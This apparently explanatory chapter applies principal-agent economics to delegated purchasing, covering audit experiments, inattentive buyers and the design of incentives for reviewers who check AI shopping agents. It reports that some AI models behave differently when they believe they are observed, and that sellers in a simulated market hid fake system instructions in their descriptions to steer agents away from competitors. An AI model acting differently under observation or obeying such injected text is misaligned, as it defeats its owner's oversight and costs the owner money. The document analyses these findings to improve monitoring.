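On average, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and Olken puts it at about 8. Auditors visited some villages during construction as well as afterward, partly to show that the threat was real. Missing spending was no lower in those villages than in villages where auditors came only after the engineers had finished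 measuring, so the reduction seems to come from the threat of an audit and not from corrections the auditors imposed. The working-paper version concludes that the audits were worth their cost.

In the inspection game, an agent who is certain to be checked diverts nothing, but here almost a fifth of the money was still missing. An official can be audited without being caught. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but most faults were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and did not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. Many had more to fear from voters, and in villages whose head faced reelection within two years, audits cut missing spending to about 6%.

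The purchasing owner also has to check more often when checks are weak. If a check exposes only one diversion in four, the owner must check 80% of the employee's orders to give him a 20% risk of being caught, which costs $3.20 per purchase instead of 80 cents. If a check exposes fewer than one in five, he will divert even when the owner checks every order, unless the penalty rises.

Officials also took money where it was hard to see, by overstating quantities. The prices they reported were close to market prices even without the threat of an audit. Villagers can check the price of gravel with any supplier, but they have to dig up part of the road to find out how much was used. Audits also seem to have pushed officials toward favors that the auditors did not examine. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on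 the road, and relatives of village government members were 8 points more likely. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of nepotism, though relatives may have been more reliable workers.

An owner who checks one thing may therefore increase divergence in another. An employee who knows that the owner compares prices may choose a supplier who charges the right price for inferior goods. The owner's records would then show a falling divergence rate, even though part of the loss had only shifted from price to quality.

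Olken also tried having villagers do more of the monitoring. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but missing spending hardly changed overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their pay, but anyone could leave questions about the gravel to someone else.

### Approval before the purchase

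Olken's auditors mostly checked work after the money had been spent. Many organizations instead require approval before an official can spend anything, which can cost more than it saves. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat tested this for *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* in a field experiment with 600 government procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought everyday supplies such as paper and toner, and needed approval from a separate accounting office before paying a supplier. That office could ask for more documents or delay the payment.

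Bandiera and colleagues randomly gave some officers more autonomy, including cash they could spend without advance approval and a fixed list of the documents the accounting office could demand. Other officers could earn a bonus for getting good value, and a third group was offered both. Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by about 9% without lowering quality. The effect was larger where the accounting office tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average and helped mainly where the office did not cause delays.

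In the inspection game, agents divert more when they are checked less, but in Punjab, officers paid lower prices if the accounting office had less control over them. The office was itself an agent with its own interests, and suppliers who wait months for their money are likely to charge more. If slow approval added 9% to the price of a $45 order, the owner would lose another $4, doubling the cost of a check from $4 to $8. The checking threshold would then rise from 2% to 4%.

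This is consistent with Olken, because the two experiments changed different kinds of monitoring. The officers in Punjab still had to account for their purchases afterward. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the Punjab research, recommends combining more freedom before a purchase with rigorous audits after it. Late audits can deter an employee who has a bonus to lose, but they recover less of the owner's money because a wrong order may no longer be refundable.

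### When shareholders look elsewhere

Company managers sometimes have shareholders who are too busy to watch them. Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2017), in *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions*, found a way to identify when this happens. A pension fund that owns shares in both a carmaker and several banks will probably watch the carmaker less closely during a banking crisis. Nothing about the carmaker has changed, so a change in its managers' behavior is more likely to be a response to the fund's distraction.

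Firms with distracted shareholders were more likely to announce acquisitions outside their industry that destroyed value. They were also more likely to grant their chief executives stock options at suspiciously favorable times, and less likely to fire them for bad performance. The firms' share returns were abnormally low. A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #65* shows returns from six months before a corporate announcement to three years after it. Both lines start at about +6%, but the line for high distraction ends near −10% and the line for low distraction ends around −4%.

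Some of this may have happened without any manager noticing that shareholders were distracted. An attentive fund might have talked managers out of a bad acquisition they sincerely believed in, so distraction would let more bad acquisitions through even if managers proposed no more of them. Well-timed stock options look more like managers taking advantage of the distraction. The inspection game covers only this deliberate behavior, while the simple $4 check covers honest mistakes.

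Lenders can also lose when shareholders are distracted. Using the same measure of distraction, El Ghoul, Guedhami and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Investor Attention, Agency Conflicts, and the Cost of Debt*, found that firms with distracted shareholders pay more to borrow, especially when the chief executive is powerful. Lenders apparently charge more when they expect worse behavior, much as Jensen and Meckling's buyers paid less for a founder's shares. The effect came mainly from investors who both lent to a firm and owned its shares, and so could see the distraction directly.

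### When control lowers effort

Checks can also discourage people who would have worked well without them. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a 2006 paper by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, reports an experiment in which one participant had 120 points and could give some to a partner, who received two for each one given. The partner first chose whether to require a minimum gift. Participants gave about 17.5 points on average when partners required at least 10, compared with about 23 when partners left the choice free. The minimum forced some people to give more than they otherwise would have, but others cut their gifts toward it because they took it as a sign of distrust.

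The size of this effect varies. With a minimum of 20 points, the extra giving forced by the rule made up for nearly all of the lost goodwill. When Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment with several groups of participants in 2012, they again found hidden costs, but these were usually not large enough to cancel out the benefit of control. In Dittrich and Kocher's laboratory study *Monitoring and Pay* (2011), employers chose both the wage and how closely to monitor. Employees repaid good treatment with more effort, but relying on that alone was not profitable for employers.

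Whether this matters for purchasing depends on what the owner controls. An employee who used to get five quotes for every large order might get only three after the owner makes three compulsory. The owner would see full compliance with the rule and pay higher prices. A random check for secret payments from suppliers is less likely to have this effect, since an honest employee would not have to change what he does.

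### Agents that face no fines

Checks deter an agent only if it has something to lose. An AI shopping agent has no bonus to forfeit, and if *F* is zero, the required checking rate *b*/(*b* + *F*) is 100%. So if such an agent favors purchases its owner would not want, random checks catch some of them but do not discourage the rest. Becker's advice also fails, because the owner has no fine to raise.

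The company that provides the agent, unlike the agent itself, can lose business when steering is discovered. Suppose it earns $2 each time the agent steers an order toward a more expensive seller, and loses $98 in future profit if the owner finds out and leaves. Checking slightly more than 2% of orders would then be enough to deter it, at a cost to the owner of about $8 a month. This works only if the owner can recognize the steering and is willing to switch. If owners take a poor choice for an honest mistake, the company loses little and gains from leaving the agent as it is.

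One customer's discovery can also help all the others if it becomes public, because the company then risks losing many customers at once. Each customer may therefore need to check very little, but each would prefer to leave the checking to someone else, as the Javanese villagers did with the gravel.

Researchers have found that some AI models behave differently when they believe someone is observing them, so the orders an agent expected someone to check may not show how it handles the others. If the owner selects orders to check by a separate random draw after the agent has chosen, the agent cannot know in advance which orders to treat with more care. The draw also gives the owner a fair sample for estimating the divergence rate, even when it deters nothing.

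The results from Punjab probably carry over to shopping agents better than those on deterrence, since the cost of waiting for approval does not depend on who places the order. A fare can rise while an agent waits for its owner to approve the purchase. The findings on the hidden costs of control are a weaker guide, because in the experiments those costs came from people who resented being distrusted. If an agent that used to get more than three quotes gets only three once its owner requires three, it has more likely followed the instruction literally than taken offense, but the owner still ends up with fewer quotes.

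## How sellers respond to buyers who have stopped looking

An owner who stops looking at purchases can lose money even if the agent's behavior doesn't change, because sellers may find that they no longer lose customers when they raise prices. The agent still buys the right coffee from the usual shop, but the coffee costs more. The divergence rate has not changed, and the agent has done nothing wrong, unlike the employee who took payments from a supplier.

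### The best price when few buyers notice

Suppose a shop buys an item for $30 and sells it to many owners at a price *P*. The price it can charge depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage of sales lost when buyers see the price rise by 1%. Let *a* be the probability that a buyer notices a price rise. A buyer who doesn't notice keeps buying.

1. If every buyer noticed, a 1% rise would lose the shop ε% of its sales. If each buyer notices with probability *a*, the shop loses only *a*ε%.
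2. On 100 sales, the rise brings in an extra 1% of *P* per sale, or *P* in total.
3. It also loses the shop *a*ε sales, each of which earned *P* − $30.
4. The shop keeps raising the price until the gain equals the loss, so at the best price *P* = *a*ε(*P* − $30). The markup, as a share of the price, is then

(*P* − $30)/*P* = 1/(*a*ε)

If ε is 3, the shop does best by charging $45 when every buyer notices, and more when some don't.

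| Price rises that buyers notice | Shop's best price | Extra cost of 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $45.00 | $0 |
| 90% | $47.65 | $265 |
| 80% | $51.43 | $643 |
| 67% | $60.00 | $1,500 |
| 50% | $90.00 | $4,500 |

Few real shops would raise prices as far as the bottom row, because people are more likely to notice a doubled price than a small rise. A spending limit of $60 per purchase would also stop the agent from paying more.

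Smaller price rises can still cancel the benefit of a better agent. When the agent in the example improved from a 3% divergence rate to 1.5%, the owner stopped making the $4 check and gained $175 a month. A price rise of $1.75 per order, or about 4%, would cancel that gain. If buyers notice prices only when they check orders, the shop will raise its price that much once buyers miss about 7% of increases. The earlier proof that an informed owner gains from a better agent does not cover this case, because it assumes that prices don't depend on checking.

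The shop responds to its buyers as a group. If it charges everyone the same and raises its price when other owners stop checking, an owner who still checks must also pay the higher price or find a cheaper shop. If only one owner stops checking, that owner pays no more than before, so here too each owner is tempted to leave the checking to others.

### Road tolls after drivers stopped handing over cash

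Electronic toll systems such as E-ZPass deduct the toll as a car drives through, so the driver no longer counts out the money. Finkelstein (2009), in *E-ZTAX*, collected the toll histories of 123 publicly owned roads, bridges and tunnels in the United States, averaging about 50 years each. By 2005, 87 of them had adopted electronic collection. Because they adopted it in different years, she could compare toll changes at facilities with and without it.

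Drivers who paid tolls electronically knew much less about the price than those who paid cash. In a survey of 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show, 85% of electronic payers guessed their toll wrong, compared with 31% of cash payers. A survey of regular commuters into New York found a similar gap.

After a facility adopted electronic collection, its toll rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have. The average annual rise across all facilities and years was 2%. Electronic payment levels off at around 60% of tolls after about 14 years, and Finkelstein estimates that by then tolls are 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash.

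Traffic also became less sensitive to tolls, as the pricing formula assumes. Under cash collection, a 10% toll increase reduced traffic by about 0.6%, and this response shrank by roughly a tenth with every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of tolls paid electronically. But the response was so weak even under cash collection that an authority interested only in revenue would have charged far more.

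Under cash collection, toll increases were much smaller in state election years than in other years, which suggests that politics held tolls down. Finkelstein found no such restraint under electronic collection, so the authorities may have been responding to inattentive voters as well as inattentive drivers. Private shops don't face elections, so the size of the toll increase is a poor guide to what they would do.

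Finkelstein tested several other explanations. Construction projects did not account for the increases, and traffic, revenue and tolls showed no unusual trend before adoption. Finkelstein also tested whether tolls rose because electronic payment saves time, which might make drivers willing to pay more. Tolls did not rise faster on roads where drivers had previously stopped most often to pay, and they barely changed when bridges and tunnels began collecting at one end instead of both.

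Cash tolls rose along with electronic ones, so drivers who still paid cash also paid more because of other drivers' inattention. Tolls rose about as much where authorities sent monthly statements automatically as where drivers had to ask for them, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect of automatic statements.

Less visible prices do not always favor the seller. Among the Massachusetts drivers who guessed wrong, electronic payers overestimated the toll by $1.33 on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. People who overestimate a price may buy less, and Finkelstein shows that in theory the seller's best price could then rise or fall.

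### Using more at the same price

Traffic did not increase under electronic tolls, so drivers' extra spending came from higher prices. Electricity customers who stopped looking at their bills, by contrast, spent more because they used more electricity. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, studied customers of Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. He compared their electricity use before and after they enrolled in automatic payment with that of customers who had not enrolled.

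Automatic payment raised residential use by 4% to 6% and commercial use by 8%, according to Duke University's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015). Low-income customers on a plan that spread their costs evenly over the year used 7% more. The records run from 1994 to 2010 and include more than 14 million monthly residential bills. Each comparison was between customers of the same utility, so a general change in its rates would not explain the difference.

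Customers chose when to enroll, so a change in their lives may have led them both to enroll and to use more energy. A new parent, for example, may set up automatic payments to save time and also run the heating more. Comparing the same customers before and after enrollment does not remove the effect of such changes.

Sexton estimates that the extra use cost residential customers $1.6 million in 2010. Their loss was only the difference between what they paid for the extra electricity and what it was worth to them. A household with a shopping agent could similarly drink more coffee because the agent never lets it run out, even if no shop raises its prices.

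### Subscriptions that nobody cancels

A seller can also profit from inattention by continuing to charge for something the customer no longer wants. Each unwanted renewal is a divergence, even though the customer once chose the subscription.

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) measured how often this happens using data from a large US payment card network. When a card expires or goes missing, subscribers usually have to enter the new card's details to keep a service, so they must decide whether they still want it. Across ten popular services, about 8% of the original subscribers left in each of the two months around a card replacement, compared with 2% in other months.

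From this pattern, Einav and colleagues estimate that subscribers make an active decision in only 18% of ordinary months. This inattention raises sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would earn if customers decided every month. The increase ranges from 14% for one service to 230% for another. At the second service, the average subscription would last 3.9 months instead of 14.2 if customers were fully attentive. Requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue.

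A few of the services also raised their prices by $1 or $2 a month during the study, with a negligible effect on cancellations. That fits the assumption that many buyers don't notice price rises, though even buyers who noticed might not cancel over such a small increase.

Some subscribers may know what they are paying but put off canceling because it is a nuisance. The card data cannot distinguish this from inattention. When Einav and colleagues attribute all the inertia to the trouble of switching, their estimate of the average increase in revenue rises to about 120%. Strulov-Shlain argues in *Discussion*, a set of slides commenting on the study, that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but that the harm depends on why they don't cancel.

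The revenue estimates also hold prices and the number of new subscribers fixed. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically. Some buyers therefore protect themselves in advance, much as the investors Jensen and Meckling describe pay less for a firm's shares when they expect its manager to overspend.

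### What sways an AI shopper

In these three cases, a machine handled the payment but did not choose what to buy. A toll transponder, for example, pays the toll on whichever road the driver chooses. An AI shopping agent does compare products, so how far a seller can exploit the buyer's inattention depends on what the agent detects.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that showed an AI agent eight products in two rows of four, in categories such as toothpaste and washing machines. They asked the agent to buy whatever would suit a typical person, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Because the changes were random, differences in the agent's choices show the effect of each change.

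The table below is for a product that the agent initially picks 10% of the time. The last two columns show how much the seller could raise the price without losing sales if the product gained the store's "Overall Pick" label or moved from the bottom row to the top.

| Model | Picked with "Sponsored" label | Picked with "Overall Pick" label | Price rise offset by "Overall Pick" | Price rise offset by top row |
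|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% | about 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% | about 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% | 17% |

The agents were less likely to choose advertised items but much more likely to choose items the store recommended. By these estimates, a $45 item could sell for about $86 with the recommendation label and be as attractive to Claude Sonnet 4 as it was at $45 without it. A store that controls the labels and the order of items on the page could therefore keep much of the gain, for example by charging sellers a higher commission.

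Without instructions to save money, the agents were about as sensitive to price as people are, with elasticities of 1.6 to 2.2. When Allouah and colleagues told them to ignore position and prioritize price, they became much more price-sensitive and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" label. Position still mattered, even when the agents received the products as a plain text list instead of a web page.

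Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agent. The researchers gave a second AI the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The rewrite raised that product's market share by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was shopping. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a quarter produced significant gains, the largest almost 24 points.

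An owner checking the order would probably miss all of this, because the receipt doesn't show what the agent passed over.

Agents may be easier to sway than people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found that agents are strongly biased even though they lack the mental limits that explain many human biases. According to an MIT Media Lab summary of this line of work, persuasive messages shifted agents' choices between otherwise identical products, and people were far less sensitive to such signals. The summary also reports that agents treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule.

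### When the sellers have agents too

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop from businesses also run by AI agents, in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Up to 100 customers looked for Mexican food or a building contractor among 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements. It could ask the businesses questions before paying, whereas the agent in the mock store chose from a fixed page.

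When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Both models did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves.

The total benefit to customers also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100. It dropped by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

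The agents also chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better. But if agents take it regardless, a business gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its price, and it can charge more as long as it answers first.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some claimed false awards or invented customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive businesses hid fake system instructions in their descriptions, telling the agent to avoid every competitor. When the agent ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open-weight models, the businesses that did this often received all the payments. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly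 all of them.

### What improved with newer models

Newer models are better at tasks with one right answer. In the mock store, when one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o failed 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. The newest models in that test also followed simple instructions about budget, color and brand almost perfectly.

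The models did not improve as steadily in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted false claims in the simulated market, was also one of two models that always accepted the first offer in some conditions. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top. In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Allouah and colleagues still found strong position biases, which varied between providers and between versions of the same model. The team's later poster, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports the same general pattern.

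All of the models named here are about a year old or more, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the agents on sale in December 2026. Sellers, like owners, have to watch for updates, because a description written for one version may not work on the next.

### Agents that keep sellers honest

Prices don't have to rise when owners ignore them, as long as their agents compare them. In the pricing formula, *a* is the probability that whoever chooses the seller notices a price rise. If every agent compares prices, *a* is 1 and the shop's best price is still $45, even if no owner looks. If agents also switch shops twice as readily as people do, ε is 6 and the best price falls to $36, which saves each owner $900 on 100 orders.

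Agents have some of the habits this requires. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five AI models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did. They were less likely to inspect products further down the page, but rank affected them less than it affected people. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list.

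An agent that compares shops is also hard to fool with a series of small increases. A person who remembers roughly what the coffee cost last month might accept ten rises of 1%. The agent might miss the first rise, but after ten the shop would be charging 10% more than its rivals, and even older models seldom missed a difference that large.

This protection works best when several shops sell exactly the same thing, such as a particular printer cartridge. It is weaker for hotels, because a hotel can offer an attractive price and save money on things the agent cannot see, or write a description that makes the agent more likely to choose it. The protection also requires the agent to compare offers, and an agent set to reorder the same item from the same shop every month does no more comparing than a toll transponder.

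When a shop charges all its customers the same price, agents that compare prices can lower it for everyone. The effect can also run the other way, as when people who paid tolls electronically raised them for people who paid cash. But a shop that negotiates with each agent separately may learn which ones never ask for another quote and charge their owners more.

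## Paying someone else to check

A firm that delegates thousands of purchases usually appoints an accounts clerk, an outside auditor or a second AI system to check them. A human reviewer is also an agent in Jensen and Meckling's sense, because the owner cannot see how carefully the reviewer checks.

Suppose a full check takes $2 worth of the reviewer's effort and catches every divergence. An owner who could see that effort would pay $2 per check and use a reviewer whenever the agent diverged in more than 1% of orders.

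### Why a better agent makes reviewers expensive

An owner who cannot see effort can pay for results instead, with a bonus for each order that turns out right.

1. A reviewer who checks every order always earns the bonus, but spends $2 of effort each time.
2. A reviewer who approves everything spends nothing. If the agent diverges in 5% of orders, he still earns the bonus 95% of the time.
3. Checking therefore raises his average pay by 5% of the bonus. The bonus has to be at least $40 to make up for $2 of effort.
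4. If the agent diverges in only 0.5% of orders, the bonus has to be $400.

The owner pays this bonus on every correct order, including those the agent got right by itself. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

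| Divergence rate | Bonus per correct order | Average loss per order without a reviewer | Cheaper choice | Undetected, per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 | $40 | Reviewer | 0% |
| 10% | $20 | $20 | Either | 0% or 10% |
| 5% | $40 | $10 | No reviewer | 5% |
| 0.5% | $400 | $1 | No reviewer | 0.5% |

With this kind of pay, the owner hires a reviewer only if the agent diverges in more than 10% of orders, instead of 1%. If the agent diverges in 5% of orders, the owner hires no reviewer and loses $1,000 a month that $200 of effort would have prevented.

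A better agent can now also leave the owner worse off. When the divergence rate falls from 20% to 10%, the owner's cost doubles from $10 to $20 per order. The earlier proof that an informed owner gains from a better agent depends on a given amount of checking costing the same at every divergence rate, which is not true here. The same thing happens at more realistic rates when the stakes are higher: if an uncaught divergence loses the owner $20,000, an improvement from 5% to 1% raises the cost per order from $40 to $200.

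Bastani and Cachon expect firms to delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last choice can make sense in the $20,000 case, because the owner loses an average of $100 per order by leaving an agent that diverges in 0.5% of orders unchecked, but pays only $40 per order for a reviewer with an agent that diverges in 5%.

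### Other ways to pay for accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses. In their model, an AI errs with probability *p*, and the reviewer's effort determines his chance of catching an error. The owner pays according to which results are correct, and payments cannot be negative.

Their first theorem covers linear schemes, such as a fixed payment for each correct result, or for each one in a random sample. If the reviewer cares only about his average pay, keeping his effort above a given level costs at least *C*/*p* per order, where *p* is the error rate and *C* depends on the level of effort. A tenfold fall in the error rate therefore raises the minimum cost tenfold.

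The second theorem covers any scheme in which pay depends only on which results are correct and never falls when more results are correct. Such schemes include prizes for high accuracy over a whole batch and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. Pay must still grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, but the guaranteed minimum grows more slowly, in proportion to log(1/*p*) for a reviewer who does not mind risk. If *p* falls from 5% to 0.5%, this minimum rises by about 77%.

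The logarithm appears because effort can improve accuracy only where the AI has made a mistake. As accuracy *x* approaches 100%, pay must rise more and more steeply, at a rate of at least *C*/(1 − *x*). Adding up those increases gives *C* log(1/(1 − *x*)).

The proof of the second theorem requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. An owner who knows the rate can pay less by using a rule designed for it. Suppose the owner pays one bonus for a month in which all 100 orders are right. At a 5% divergence rate, a reviewer who reads nothing has a 0.6% chance of such a month, so a bonus of about $201 is enough to repay $200 of effort. That is about $2 per order instead of $40.

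If the agent diverges on 0.5% of orders, a reviewer who reads nothing has a perfect month 61% of the time, and the bonus rises to $507. At 0.05%, the bonus rises to $4,100. Pooling orders therefore works well only while the agent makes several errors per batch. It also exposes the reviewer to bad luck. With the 5% agent, a careful reviewer who misses one divergence in ten will lose the bonus in about four months out of ten.

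Penalizing the reviewer for missed divergences seems cheaper, but the penalty must be larger when divergences are rarer. The owner could pay $2 per order and take back $40 for each divergence the reviewer misses. If only 0.5% of orders diverged, the penalty would have to be $400, twice what the reviewer earns in a month.

The owner could also pay the reviewer only for the errors he catches. A $40 bonus when the agent makes errors on 5% of orders, or a $400 bonus when it makes them on 0.5%, costs $2 per order on average. The theorems do not rule this out, because such pay depends on who corrected the error as well as on the final result. At the lower error rate, however, the reviewer would earn his $400 about once every two months, and he might be tempted to cause errors himself and then report them.

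Each of these schemes also requires someone to find out which orders were right. If nobody ever learns that the agent passed over a cheaper flight, the owner can't reward the reviewer for noticing it or penalize him for missing it.

### Sending reviewers the doubtful orders

Bastani and Cachon find that organizations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with one that is equally reliable at everything. The earlier mix of orders shows why. The ninety routine orders diverged 0.5% of the time and the ten unusual ones 12% of the time, for an average of 1.65%. A reviewer who cannot tell them apart needs a bonus of $121 per correct order, or about $12,000 a month. If the owner sends him only the unusual orders, the bonus falls to $16.67 and the monthly cost to $167, which is less than the $240 of losses he prevents.

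An experiment supports this kind of targeting. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted pictures with advice from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had solved the picture themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had solved the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

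The targeted bonus made people less likely to follow bad advice and improved the results. The flat bonus led some people to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy. However, the experiment paid people for working independently, not for catching an agent's errors.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also favor dividing the work. People in their study put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions on those cases added almost nothing. The policy depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. An agent that is confidently wrong about what "near the beach" means would never send that booking to a reviewer.

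### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose a way to motivate reviewers without relying on the agent's own mistakes. The owner puts errors into a random share of the orders and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one he catches. The owner knows the right answer for these orders, so the reviewer is easy to judge.

If the owner plants errors in 5% of orders and pays the reviewer $40 for each one he catches, checking an order earns him $2 on average, whether the agent itself diverges in 5% of orders, 0.5% or none. As long as the reviewer can't tell the planted errors from real ones, he has to read every order to find them, and he catches the real ones along the way.

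More generally, a reviewer who does not mind risk increases his effort *e* until

ρ*b* × *d*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here ρ is the planting rate, *b* is the bonus, *d*(*e*) is the chance of catching an error and *c*(*e*) is the cost of effort. The left side is what a little more effort earns him, the right side is what it costs him, and neither includes the agent's error rate.

In the example, the bonuses come to $200 a month. Someone also has to prepare each planted error and make sure the order doesn't go through if the reviewer misses it. If that work costs $10 per error, five planted errors bring the total to $250 a month, or $2.50 per order. Planting one error a month for a $200 bonus would give the same average reward and cost only $210. But a reviewer who dislikes risk would work less hard for a 1% chance of $200 than for a 5% chance of $40.

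Planting makes the reviewer's effort affordable, but the review may still cost more than the losses it prevents. At $2.50 per order, a reviewer is worth hiring only if the agent diverges in more than 1.25% of orders. With the agent that diverges in 0.5% of orders, the owner would spend $250 a month to prevent $100 of losses.

Yin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated reviewers, who corrected an AI's labels for survey and protein data. The method reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70% to 80% less money. The simulated reviewers responded to bonuses as the theory predicts. The method still did better than the alternatives when they made only a quarter to three quarters of the expected effort, but real reviewers could differ in other ways.

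**Recognizable planted errors.** If the reviewer can spot the planted errors at a glance, he has no reason to read the other orders. Suppose he can spot half of them this way. Of every 100 orders, 2.5 then have obvious planted errors, and the remaining 97.5 include 2.5 with hidden ones. Reading one of those remaining orders earns him only about $1.03 on average, so he stops. To get him reading again, the owner has to raise the bonus to $78. The owner also pays that amount for the obvious errors, so monthly bonuses rise from $200 to $390.

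The agent's own past mistakes are the most convincing errors to plant, but a very reliable agent makes few. At a 0.5% error rate, 100 orders a month produce one mistake every two months, and the owner can reuse it only if someone caught it.

Invented errors are easier to supply, but they can't be too minor or too obvious. A careful reviewer might reasonably accept a hotel one street farther from the beach, and anyone would notice a flight in the wrong year. Yin and colleagues point out that somewhat artificial errors can still work where finding a mistake is much harder than fixing it, as in proofreading. The errors also have to vary, since a reviewer who learns that every planted error is a wrong quantity may stop checking the dates.

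Planted errors might also keep reviewers in practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns from an AI's failures when he is engaged in the work and loses skill when he is not. To keep his skill from declining, he must be engaged in at least this share of cases:

γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from a failure and γ is how fast skill fades. If γ is a twentieth of φ, the share is 50% at a 5% failure rate and 91% at 0.5%. Planting errors in another 5% of cases would lower the 91% to about 48%, if people learn as much from planted errors as from real ones.

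### When the reviewer used to do the work

Many reviewers used to do the work themselves and can still choose to. Huang and colleagues model such a worker, whose interests differ from the institution's. The worker's best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, so two workers who differ only slightly can behave very differently.

In the earlier example, where the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating without checking is worth 3.1 units to the worker, and working by hand is worth 4.5 units minus his effort. Suppose two workers are both bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, but one needs 1.3 units of effort to do the task by hand and the other needs 1.5. The first gets 3.2 units from working by hand, so he keeps doing it, which is worth 7.1 units to the institution. The second would get 3.0, so he delegates everything unchecked, which is worth 4.9 units to the institution.

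A small difference in checking ability can also lead a worker to delegate a task he would otherwise do himself. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a worker with checking ability α who puts effort *s* into checking catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*) of the AI's mistakes. If the task takes 1 unit of effort by hand, a worker with an α of 0.34 does it himself, while one with an α of 0.36 delegates it and catches about 35% of the mistakes. The institution's value is slightly lower with the second worker, at 7.0 units instead of 7.2, even though he is better at checking. A worker with an α of 1 catches 61% of the mistakes and raises the value to 8.8.

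Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to data with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got 17 completely right and the AI got 14. With the AI, the clinician got 15 right in about a third less time. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician's drop from 17 to 15 could easily be chance, but a larger study also found little benefit from combining clinicians with AI.

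Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and his colleagues. Those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, even though the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. Radiologists with the tool gave its predictions too little weight and did not account for the fact that they and the AI were often looking at the same information. Better pay for effort would not necessarily correct these mistakes.

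If the institution can observe checking, it could pay for it directly. In Huang and colleagues' model, such a reward leads more workers to check what they delegate. For example, a purchasing department could record whether a reviewer opened the seller's page, but the reviewer could open the page without reading it.

The reviewer's beliefs about the AI also matter. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), workers divide limited capacity among projects and put less effort into each one when they think the AI is better. Workers who overrate the AI cut their effort too far, so over some range a larger AI lowers total output. Correcting their beliefs then helps the firm. But correcting workers who underrate the AI can reduce profit, because their extra caution partly made up for incentives that were too weak.

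### When firms stop paying for care

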